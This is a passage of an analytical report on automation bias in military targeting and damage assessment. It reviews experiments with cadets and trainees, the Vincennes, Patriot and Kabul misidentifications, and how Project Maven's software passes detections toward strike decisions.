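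The paper's figures for algorithm aversion have a similar problem. Kahn and colleagues report that the public rejected correct advice in 45.1% of rounds and the cadets in 44.4%, and conclude that people were readier to dismiss good advice than to accept bad advice. But only about half the rounds had correct advice, so the cadets would have had to reject it in nearly 90% of those rounds. That is very unlikely, since they identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly. The count seems to include everyone who kept their answer, even those who already agreed with the algorithm. At their practice accuracy, the cadets would have disagreed with correct advice in only about 12% of rounds, so the 45% figure is weak evidence of distrust of machines.

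The difference between cadets and the public in following wrong advice is better supported. After the researchers adjusted for practice scores, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 60% lower, though this result depends on only 20 switches by cadets. The cause is less clear, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training made the difference. West Point teaches its cadets about AI, but in the same model a person's background in AI had no detectable effect, which fits poorly with both the training explanation and the earlier curve. The public also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets and before most people had used a chatbot.

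Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser came with the "extensive testing" description and in 4.6% when it did not. Whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made little difference. The researchers consider the cadets' response to the description a sign of well-judged trust, and it was reasonable given what they had been told. It did not help them, because advisers with and without the description were wrong equally often. An analyst who hears that a damage classifier has passed extensive tests could also trust it too readily if the tests used photographs of hurricane damage rather than battle damage.

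### Labels on a gunner's screen

Participants in the aircraft experiments answered before they got advice, but those in an Australian Army project saw the machine's label while they were deciding. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes a 2024 experiment with trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each trainee played a gunner with a remote-controlled weapon, protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. In each video of about 20 seconds, a stranger appeared and produced either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera or a phone. The trainee clicked a mouse to shoot, or let the clip run to its end.

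Some clips had text labels like those that vision software attaches to objects, and others had none. The researchers made some of the labels wrong. The labels had no significant effect on the first 54 trainees. The researchers suspected that the objects were too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the footage and tested 27 more people.

| Labels shown | Right decisions, clear video | Right decisions, blurred video |
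|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Wrong | 75.9% | 72.2% |

With blurred video, trainees did slightly better with wrong labels than with correct ones, presumably by chance. But the experiment was small enough that it could have missed an effect as large as the one at West Point. Everyone watched 12 clips, so there were about 216 decisions for each kind of label in the first round and 108 in the second. The margin of error on the difference between correct and wrong labels is about 8 percentage points for clear video and 12 for blurred. Accounting for each person making several decisions would widen these margins.

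Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that the trainees might have ignored the labels because the briefing had warned them that labels could be wrong. Another possible reason is that people tend to trust their own eyes over an unfamiliar tool, particularly when the stakes are high.

However, the trainees sometimes misjudged what they saw. One of the cameras had an unusual shape, and many trainees shot the person holding it. For a stranger in military clothing with a wrong label, the researchers' model gives a 94% chance of a right decision if he held a rifle and 32% if he held the camera. Those figures are for clear video; with blurred video, they were 87% and 20%. Trainees mostly felt sure of their decisions even when they were wrong, and they were more confident with the blurred video than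 with the clear one. Correct labels could have prevented many of these mistakes, so overlooking the labels mattered more than it would have in an easy task. An analyst who is equally sure that a roof is intact might dismiss a correct report of damage.

### Strike recommendations from officers and from software

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments closer to real targeting. The researchers built a replica of an AI decision-support system used for military targeting and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). In the basic design, participants assess intelligence that either AI or human analysts provide about a target, according to the University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military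 AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*.

*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers. The gap was clearest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no evidence of automation bias.

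This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers are in awe of machines. But it compares trust in software with trust in people, so it does not show how often soldiers would approve a bad recommendation. Automation bias depends on whether trust matches accuracy. Suppose officers approve 80% of the strikes that human analysts recommend and 70% of those that software recommends, but only 60% of the software's recommendations are sound. The officers prefer human advice, but they still approve too many of the software's targets.

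According to the abstract, explanations led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully, but explanations can also make a weak case look stronger. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. Raising approval of AI-supported strikes to the level of human-supported ones is an improvement only if the additional approvals are for sound targets.

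The participants' caution about collateral damage would not necessarily protect civilians in battle damage assessment, because doubting a report that the target is destroyed may mean recommending another attack.

### When people cannot be sure what they saw

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and Clingo, 2024) reported a much more worrying result. Participants in simulated drone missions had to distinguish enemy combatants from civilians under uncertainty. They made a first choice, received a robot's advice and then made a final choice. The Houston Herald reports that 135 people took part in one experiment and 423 in the other.

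Participants' first choices were right about 70% of the time. After the robot's unreliable advice, their final choices were right only about half the time, according to *Study*, UC Merced's account of the research. With two options, that is no better than chance. Beforehand, the researchers had shown participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the aftermath of a drone strike, and had urged them to treat the simulation as real. Interviews and survey answers suggested that they took it seriously. A robot in the same room influenced them no more than one on a screen.

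This result may differ from the West Point one because of how much participants could see. The main West Point analysis left out every round in which participants couldn't check the advice, whereas Holbrook and colleagues made uncertainty part of the task. In the nine-country survey, too, people switched more often in the harder rounds. The Australian experiment with blurred video found no such pattern, but it was small. The studies also differ in their participants, instructions and kind of adviser, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

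If people defer to software more when a judgment is hard, analysts would be most likely to defer to it on the intermediate grades of damage, which are hard for people to judge. Classifiers often do worst on those grades too, so analysts might rely on the software most where it makes the most mistakes.

### A machine that is usually right

In the aircraft experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time. No armed force would knowingly field such a system, but a much more accurate one could make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 systematic review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people consistently made more automation bias errors with a system whose accuracy was constantly high than with one whose accuracy varied. A plausible explanation is that an analyst who has found nothing wrong with the last hundred reports has little reason to examine the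 next one closely.

A more accurate system can let more errors through if the analyst becomes less careful. Suppose a system produces 1,000 damage reports, of which 100 are false. The analyst checks them carefully and catches 90 of the false ones, so ten get through. An improved version produces only 50 false reports, but the analyst relaxes and catches half of them, so 25 get through. For fewer than ten to get through, the analyst would have to catch more than 80% of the false reports.

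The review's finding implies that testing the software's accuracy without an analyst could give a misleading picture of how the two will perform together. It does not imply that accurate systems generally do more harm than inaccurate ones, since a large enough fall in errors will outweigh a lapse in checking.

People could also form opposite habits with the same detector in different places. In the first section's heavily damaged city, where nearly all the system's reports were correct, an analyst might start approving them unread. An analyst who then moved to the lightly damaged city, where most reports were false, would still have that habit, though it no longer suited the evidence.

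People can follow wrong advice because they did not check it, or because they checked it and deferred anyway. More time and better pictures would help with the first problem but might not help with the second. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* describes research at the Wharton business school in which users of large language models spent less and less time scrutinising the answers, and relied on them even when they knew the answers were wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender". They studied language models in general rather than imagery, but multimodal models also give their findings as fluent text.

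### From ten aircraft to a city of buildings

Horowitz and Kahn argue that members of the public are reasonable stand-ins for the junior personnel who identify aircraft, since the task needs no special background. Their argument is fair for matching a wing shape to a guide, but assessing whether a damaged power station can still produce electricity takes knowledge that students and survey participants do not have. Experienced imagery analysts might spot more false reports, but they might also be overconfident, as the Australian trainees were. None of the experiments described here had working imagery analysts review a long series of automated detections, so the effect of their experience is uncertain.

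Whether people make their own judgment before seeing the advice probably matters as well. In the aircraft and drone experiments, participants gave an answer before they saw the machine's advice, so they knew when it disagreed with them. Damage assessment software normally shows analysts buildings that it has already marked. They may never form an independent opinion, and so would have no disagreement to notice. The experiments could therefore understate how often analysts would accept a false report. Analysts could grade each building before seeing the software's answer, but this would lose much of the time the software is supposed to save.

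Advice that contradicts a person's own judgement gives them a reason to look again. Some hallucinated detections would not, because they would match what the analyst already expects. A place name that leads a multimodal model to report damage in an intact scene can also lead an analyst to expect damage there, and the false report then confirms that belief. The experiments counted cases in which wrong advice changed someone's mind, so they would have missed cases in which it reassured them.

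The experiments were also short. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and the Australian session about 20. Participants did not have to keep checking reports through a night shift or search for something rare. In war, weeks can pass before anyone discovers that an approval was a mistake, as they did before the ground survey in Kosovo, so analysts have little chance to learn when to distrust their software.

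The largest gap concerns damage that the software misses. Kahn and colleagues could measure only whether people followed wrong advice, since participants who got no advice had no opportunity to change their answers. The Australian clips without labels showed how trainees performed without the software, but not what happens when software labels most objects on a screen and leaves out the one that matters.

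Such misses would be hard for an analyst to correct. In the lightly damaged city, the system misses 200 damaged buildings among the 93,300 it leaves unmarked, so someone checking unmarked buildings at random would have to look at about 470 to find one. Few people would keep doing that, even if they had no automation bias.

### Does the evidence show that people rubber-stamp targets?

Many legal scholars expect human approval of AI-generated targets to become a formality. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that cognitive bias, system errors and speed can distort human oversight. *The Erosion of Humane Judgement in Targeting* (2026) warns that heavy reliance on computational models could displace the judgement needed to decide whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. *Designing Lethal Decisions*, an article from West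 Point's Modern War Institute, argues that a last-minute human override is the least reliable way to correct an algorithm's mistake in combat, because the person has little time and incomplete information.

Even an unbiased reviewer will miss errors if the procedure allows too little time to find them. The best-known example is testimony about Lavender, an Israeli system that helped identify people in Gaza as suspected militants. An intelligence officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target and serving as a "stamp of approval", according to a +972 Magazine account relayed by Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine ‘Lavender’ To Target Hamas*.

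Kahn and colleagues doubt the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If so, the explanation for mistaken strikes would change more than the danger of them. If commanders had decided to accept a certain rate of error, an officer who approved targets quickly was carrying out a policy, and training that officer to be more sceptical would achieve little. They also say that armed forces in general can, through standing procedures, instruct people to trust a system more than they should.

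Shereshevsky, the clearest critic of the legal scholars, objects that they often treat automation bias as a fact without citing evidence from targeting, and that they overlook research on algorithm aversion. He writes that the assumption is repeated so often that it "risks becoming conventional wisdom". Dobos and colleagues add that optimists and pessimists about military AI both assume soldiers will pay attention to it. Past accidents do not settle whether people rely on automation too much or too little, since researchers cite the 2003 Patriot missile accidents as cases of too much reliance and the USS Vincennes's 1988 attack on an airliner as a case of too little. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* surveyed senior American officers about what shapes their trust in AI, but such surveys record attitudes and cannot show what the officers would do under pressure.

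Shereshevsky is right that nobody has established how common rubber-stamping is in real targeting. His experiments, which he presents as a single study with clear limitations, do not show that it is rare. The other evidence is enough to reject the strongest claims on either side. Cadets kept most of their right answers when an algorithm contradicted them, so deference is not inevitable. But they gave up some even with the evidence in front of them, and participants in the drone simulation lost all the accuracy they had started with.

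He also considers automation bias less serious than the danger that armed forces would attack far more of what the law permits, even if every AI recommendation were accurate. A traditional process might find 100 lawful targets in a year, he writes, while an AI system could generate 50 in a day. For one reviewer working around the clock, that increase would cut the time available to check each target from more than three days to 29 minutes.

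Approval rates from a real operation would not show by themselves whether officers follow a machine's wrong identifications. An officer who approves 95% of recommendations is doing the job well if 95% of them are sound, but is approving many bad ones if only 70% are. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to independently check a sample of the recommendations, including some the officer rejected.

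## The Vincennes, Patriot and Kabul misidentifications

After a mistaken attack, investigators can often reconstruct what a machine displayed and what the people using it believed. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. In 2003 American Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft, and in 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine other civilians. No AI interpreted imagery in any of these cases. The inquiries show where someone could have stopped these attacks, but because all three cases are known failures, they cannot show how often such mistakes happen.

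### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian vessels when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, on Iran's southern coast. The ship had Aegis, a radar and computer system that tracks aircraft and guides missiles to them. According to AeroXplorer's *Mixed Signals*, the Vincennes fired two missiles at the plane seven minutes after take-off. They killed all 290 people on board.

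The crew thought an Iranian F-14 fighter was approaching, partly because of a mistake about identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which an aircraft's transponder automatically replies to a coded radar signal. Crew members reported a Mode II reply, a military signal associated with Iranian F-14s, but the ship's recordings contained only Mode III, according to Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*.

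The first public account contained similar errors. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared the initial public statements of Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, with the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation. The last row of the table compares the crew's reports with the recordings.

| | First reported | Later found |
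|---|---|---|
| Speed | Over 500 mph | 400–475 mph |
| Altitude | 7,000–9,000 feet, diving | 10,000 feet, climbing |
| Route | Outside the civilian air corridor | Inside it |
| IFF reply | Mode II | Mode III |

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), treats the incident as a case of bias against automation. It states that Aegis worked correctly and identified a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off. The study is right about the climb, but "identified a civilian aircraft" overstates what Aegis did. Aegis displayed correct data consistent with an airliner, but military aircraft also use Mode III, as the fact-checking site Snopes points out, so the crew still had to work out what the aircraft was.

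This was probably not algorithm aversion either, since Kahn and colleagues write that the crew did not seem to recognise the information in front of them. The effect was the same as if the crew had rejected correct data, but telling them to trust Aegis more would have done little good if they already believed it was showing them a diving F-14.

Comparing two altitude readings a few seconds apart, or checking a console for the Mode II reply, could have stopped the mistake. A nearby ship, the USS Sides, judged the aircraft non-hostile only seconds before the Vincennes fired. The Vincennes sent seven radio warnings, four on a military emergency frequency and three on a civilian one, but did not try the air traffic control frequencies on which an airliner was most likely to respond. The crew took the silence as a sign of hostility, although an airliner that had missed the warnings would also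 have been silent.

Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the investigation blamed the operators rather than the equipment. But Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci planned to change the Aegis displays as well as give operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. A system can have the right data and still display them in a way that tired or frightened people misread.

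### Two friendly aircraft in Iraq

Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its job was to stop ballistic missiles. Crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

On the night of 22 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait tracked a British Tornado returning to base. The software classified it as an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards the battery. The crew queried its IFF, got no reply, and fired, killing both airmen. Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found many opportunities to prevent the accident:

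- The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. They were so broad that a Tornado starting its descent met them.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.
- Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic.
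- The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The Patriot crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. They had practised recognising threats but not false alarms. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) gives a narrower explanation, that the failed IFF led Patriot to misidentify the aircraft. The British inquiry agreed that a working encrypted IFF would have prevented the attack, but it did not accept that a silent transponder should have been enough to cause it.

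Commanders then ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that the software could not fire before someone had double-checked the target. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, describes how this safeguard failed within weeks. Radar interference created a track for a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

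The Tornado was a real object with the wrong label. The false ballistic missile track matched no real object, but it came from a misleading radar signal, so it was not a hallucinated detection.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the recommendation was unfair and attributed it to hindsight. He argued that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and that the officer either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode.

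### One wrong shot in 20,500 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. It succeeded against eight and probably against the ninth.

American Patriot crews made 11 engagements in total, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of how the Army had designed and tested the system for human operators. Two of the 11, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the campaign, so the error rate was only one wrong engagement per 20,500 flights. But friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1, so even a tiny error rate was dangerous. To keep the friendly share of engagements below 1%, Patriot would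 have needed fewer than one wrong engagement per about 450,000 flights.

The panel found that the encrypted IFF had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and that air defence units shared too little information. It also found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control.

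The Army had reason to expect the software's mistakes. Hawley found that operational tests had already shown that Patriot tended to misclassify what it was tracking, but operator training did not cover the problem. The prevailing culture favoured "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened some of the skills officers needed to track other air traffic.

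This was automation bias, but the excess trust began as Army policy and then became the crews' habit. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a symbol on a screen, no IFF reply and a minute to decide, whereas the West Point cadets who resisted an algorithm's wrong advice could see the aircraft. A more sceptical crew might have waited, but it would still have lacked the information needed to identify the aircraft.

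Withdrawing trust also had a drawback. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so this effectively took Patriot out of the war, though luckily no more missiles came.

The Army later added checks on engagement decisions and taught operators to question the software's classifications. According to Hawley, the Army did not lengthen training much, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

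### How the Army and Navy set up their systems

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis because the two have similar functions. Both can identify targets automatically or leave that to people, and both can be set to fire only when a person gives the command or to fire automatically unless a person intervenes. The researchers argue that the Army organised Patriot around trust in the machine, while the Navy organised Aegis around human judgement.

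The evidence for the Army half is strong. Army guidance from 2002, a year before the invasion, made automatic engagement the default, and the Defense Science Board, the British inquiry and Hawley all describe training that encouraged trust in the software. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the incidents Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the mistaken engagement. The British account of the Tornado incident, in which the Patriot crew decided to fire, is consistent with this. In the F/A-18 incident, however, an officer's order released a launch he had not intended.

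The evidence about the Navy is weaker. Kahn and colleagues note that several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft, and that a Navy training manual warns that IFF equipment may malfunction. But the manual dates from 1991, so it cannot show how the Navy had trained the Vincennes crew three years earlier. It also tells sailors who have little time and no correct IFF reply that "we must assume that the contact is an enemy", so scepticism about the equipment would not protect an airliner.

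Aegis and Patriot differed in design as well as in the organisations that ran them. Kahn and colleagues note in their own comparison that sailors can turn on three of Aegis's automatic identification functions separately. Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence it. Patriot's logic came from Safeguard, an earlier system designed to defend against nuclear attack, where avoiding friendly aircraft was not the main concern. With one shootdown by Aegis and two by Patriot, 15 years apart and in different kinds of fighting, nobody can separate the effects of policy and design.

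The comparison shows why a general instruction to trust machines more, or less, would not work. More doubt about the machine might have saved the Tornado, while the sailors on the Vincennes needed to pay more attention to what their system displayed.

### Eight hours behind a white Toyota

On 26 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a suicide bomber from the Islamic State's Afghan branch, ISIS-K, killed 13 American troops and more than 100 civilians at Kabul airport. Over the next few days, American forces received more than 60 intelligence reports of further threats, several of which mentioned a white Toyota Corolla.

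On the morning of 29 August, up to six drones were watching a suspected ISIS-K compound when a white Corolla arrived. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group. Drones followed him for eight hours. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) describes the military's own investigation, parts of which The New York Times obtained through a lawsuit. The table draws on that article and on the newspaper's earlier reconstruction of Ahmadi's day.

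| What analysts saw | How they interpreted it | What Ahmadi was doing |
|---|---|---|
| A stop at the suspected compound | Contact with attackers | Collecting his employer's laptop |
| Men carefully loading the car | Explosives | Taking water home |
| An "erratic route" | Avoiding cameras before an attack | Driving colleagues to and from work |
| A man shutting a gate behind the car | An accomplice | Arriving home |

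None of these interpretations was absurd, but each sign was about as consistent with an ordinary working day. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief, or to interpret evidence in that way. Its effect can be shown with odds:

odds after a sign = odds before × (chance of the sign if he is an attacker / chance of the sign if he is not)

Suppose that a car seen at that compound had a 5% chance of belonging to an attacker, or odds of 1 to 19. Three independent signs, each twice as likely from an attacker as from anyone else, would raise the odds to 8 to 19, a probability of 30%. An analyst who wrongly treated each sign as ten times as likely from an attacker would put the probability at 98%. These invented numbers illustrate how an analyst can become nearly certain from several weak signs by overrating each one.

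Watching for longer did not solve the problem either. General Kenneth McKenzie, head of U.S. Central Command, stressed in a briefing that the strike was not rushed (U.S. Central Command, 2021), but the additional hours gave analysts more movements to interpret in the same way. Six drones following one car also do not provide six independent checks of who is driving it.

McKenzie still maintained that the compound had links to ISIS-K, and rockets did hit the airport area the next day. The Times found that the supposed safe house was the home of Ahmadi's boss. According to Khan, the military investigation placed the rocket launch about 200 metres from the compound, and the newspaper identified the launch vehicle as a white Toyota. The original intelligence may have been roughly right about the neighbourhood and the kind of car but still have led analysts to the wrong man.

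There were chances to stop the strike. One person told investigators that new intelligence had suggested the expected attack would not happen until the next day, but officers feared losing track of the car. Video from a CIA drone showed children, possibly in the car, moments before impact. A later review found evidence of a child in the military's own footage from two minutes before the strike, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*.

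### The explosion that seemed to prove the point

The missile hit the parked car at 4:53 p.m., and a large fireball followed. That day, U.S. Central Command (2021) announced that it had eliminated an imminent threat. It said "significant secondary explosions" showed that the car had contained a substantial amount of explosive material. Three days later, General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also cited secondary explosions when he defended the strike, Good Morning America reported.

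This was a mistake in battle damage assessment. Analysts were right that the missile had hit and destroyed the car, but they already expected a bomb and wrongly took the second blast as confirmation that the car had been carrying explosives. A second blast is useful evidence of explosives when it is much more likely with them than without them, but a courtyard can contain other things that burn. If a gas tank was just as likely to cause a fireball, the probability in the example above should have stayed at 30%.

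The military expressed more certainty in public than in its investigation. Khan reported that the investigation's experts disagreed about the source of the flames and called the evidence inconclusive. According to The Express Tribune, the Times looked for physical signs of a second explosion and found only one dent in a nearby gate and no blown-out walls. McKenzie eventually concluded that the most likely cause was a propane tank behind the car, though he could not rule out a small amount of explosives.

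Some of the assessment after the strike worked well. Within 20 minutes, analysts had reported possible civilian casualties. Within three hours, they had gone through the footage frame by frame and concluded that the strike had killed three children, and an officer had told two senior commanders in Afghanistan. Yet Central Command said that day that there were "no indications" of civilian casualties. Hours later, it acknowledged that there might have been some, but suggested that explosions after the strike had caused them and did not mention the children.

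The children's deaths showed that the team had misjudged who was in the courtyard, which was a good reason to re-examine its judgement about the car. They did not by themselves prove that Ahmadi was innocent, since an attacker could also have parked among civilians. The Pentagon defended the target until 17 September, a week after the Times published evidence that there had been no bomb.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, interviewed 29 people for a separate review. He found no violation of the law and attributed the strike to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). He noted that he had weeks to study data that the strike team had to assess in hours. That is a fair defence of the decision to fire, but it is less convincing for the claims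 officials kept making afterwards, when they had more time and contrary evidence.

Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* criticises Said for treating the strike as too unusual to generalise from. The time pressure was unusual, but interpreting ambiguous movements from above is not. In 2022 the Pentagon announced training on cognitive bias and a new system to reduce the risk of misidentification.

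### Would an AI detector have helped?

The Vincennes's sensors had collected the right data. Software might have combined the climb, the Mode III reply and the position in the air corridor into a label such as "probable airliner", which would have been harder to overlook than a changing altitude figure. But the crew might not have believed the label in the middle of a battle, and the software might also have treated the aircraft's approach and radio silence as signs of an attack, as the crew did.

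A better classifier could plausibly have helped Patriot distinguish a descending Tornado from the missiles Iraq had. But it would have needed an extremely low false alarm rate, and developers would have had few recordings of real attacks to train it on. A second classifier using the same radar track and the same lack of a transponder reply would probably have shared some of the first's errors. Hawley reports that Patriot's developers were already pursuing more AI as a remedy for misclassification before the war, but the problem persisted. Working communications with battalion headquarters would have been a more certain improvement.

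In Kabul, the software most likely to have helped was a detector that searched every frame of the drone footage for people. It might have flagged the child two minutes before impact, when the strike team missed the signs. But McKenzie described the people in the courtyard as partly hidden and only briefly visible, so the detector might have missed them too, or produced so many false alarms that the team ignored it.

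Finding people would not have revealed what was in the car. A multimodal model might have done worse than a simple detector if the strike team had given it the intelligence reports. Primed to expect a car bomb, it might have labeled water containers as explosives. This is a guess based on a different task, in which a place name led models to report damage in intact scenes. After the strike, a model could have described the fireball accurately and still been wrong about its cause. The military's experts could not agree on what had burned, so a confident answer from software analyzing the same footage would have deserved little weight.

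## Project Maven, from detection to target list

AI played no part in interpreting the drone footage from Kabul, although the Pentagon had spent four years building software for that job. The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to find people and vehicles in drone video, because drones were filming far more than analysts could watch. Its software now also handles target approval, the choice of weapon and damage reports. American forces used it in the 2026 air campaign against Iran, when they struck 13,000 targets in 38 days.

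### Two products called Maven

Officials and journalists use the name "Maven" for two things. NGA Maven is an imagery analysis tool that belongs to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA). Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, puts many kinds of intelligence on one map for military planners, as Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025) explains. The system's display includes computer vision detections.

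According to CSIS's explainer *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the Pentagon split responsibility for Maven in 2022. NGA took the imagery work, including the computer vision models, while the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) paid for the Smart System's licences and managed its text functions. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered oversight of the Smart System to move entirely to the CDAO within 30 days. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reported after the move that NGA still runs its own branch of Maven. The office in charge of the Smart System may therefore not be the one that built the detector, which matters when users want a recurring false alarm fixed.

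Feinberg also told officials to make the Smart System a program of record, with a regular place in the budget, by the end of the fiscal year. About 50,000 people used it in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, a Pentagon official said in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*.

### Following one false alarm

Suppose a drone films a lorry carrying long pipes, and a model labels the lorry a missile launcher. The label would go to several people before anyone fired.

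The model examines each video frame and draws a yellow box around each object it detects, normally only when its confidence score passes a threshold. In the first version, which reached Somalia in December 2017, the boxes flickered because the model recognised an object in one frame but not in the next. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote the 2026 book *Project Maven*, described the problem in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*.

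One remedy is to show a box only when the model detects the same object in, say, eight of ten frames. If a harmless object has a 20% chance of triggering an error in each frame, and the errors are independent, its chance of passing this test is about 1 in 13,000. However, a real launcher recognised in 80% of frames would pass only 68% of the time. The errors also may not be independent, because pipes on a lorry can look like a launcher in frame after frame. The rule would keep that false alarm and show it as a steady box, which would make it look convincing.

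Next, an analyst reviews the label. If the analyst has time to keep watching, seeing the lorry stop at a building site would settle the matter. The shape of the marking also affects the review. Maven's developers had to choose between an outline and a solid blob, and a blob could hide whatever a person was carrying on his shoulder. Once the analyst accepts the label, others may treat it as a human judgement, even if the analyst barely looked. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, quotes an officer who described agreeing with the algorithm as "Accept. Accept. Accept."

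Army leaders want units to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes a targeting cell of roughly 20 people. If all 20 did nothing but review targets, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time, which is plenty for a tank in an open field but too little for a lorry that needs to be watched.

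The Smart System then combines the detection with other data. At US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs operations in the Middle East, it drew on 179 sources in 2024. An intercepted phone call about a pipe delivery could show that the detection was a false alarm. Other data could make the detection look better supported without adding any evidence. For example, the analyst might mention the launcher in an intelligence report, which a language model later includes in a summary of enemy activity. The planner would then see a detection, a report and a summary that all rest on one video of a lorry.

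In the earlier example of a lightly damaged city, 27% of the system's reports were correct, rising to 87% among those confirmed by an independent source. If the second source only repeats the original detection, the figure stays at 27%, but the planner may believe it is 87%. To prevent this, the software could record which image each claim came from and count claims from the same image only once.

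Repetition over time can mislead in a similar way. According to CSIS, a former NGA technology chief for Maven told Manson that language models can absorb thousands of detections and find patterns across time. If the lorry parks at the same depot every evening, 20 false detections could look like a missile unit's routine.

Once analysts have reported a suspected launcher, other staff turn it into a target. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the process. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places not to strike. A weapons specialist chooses a munition, a lawyer advises on the consequences, and planners and operations staff turn the result into orders. Any of them could notice that the suspected launcher is actually pipes. But the weapons specialist is deciding how to destroy a launcher and the lawyer is considering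 who might be near it, and both can do their jobs well without asking whether it is a launcher. The no-strike list protects only places that somebody has recorded correctly, a weakness the strike on a school in Minab appears to have exposed.

Operators approve or reject targets, rank them and send orders to weapons from one screen, according to Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day*. Staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Ending that work removes copying mistakes, which Probasco counts among the faults of the manual process, but it also removes several chances for someone handling the target to question it. Requiring staff to check new imagery just before the strike would restore one of those chances, and the imagery might by then show that the target was misidentified.

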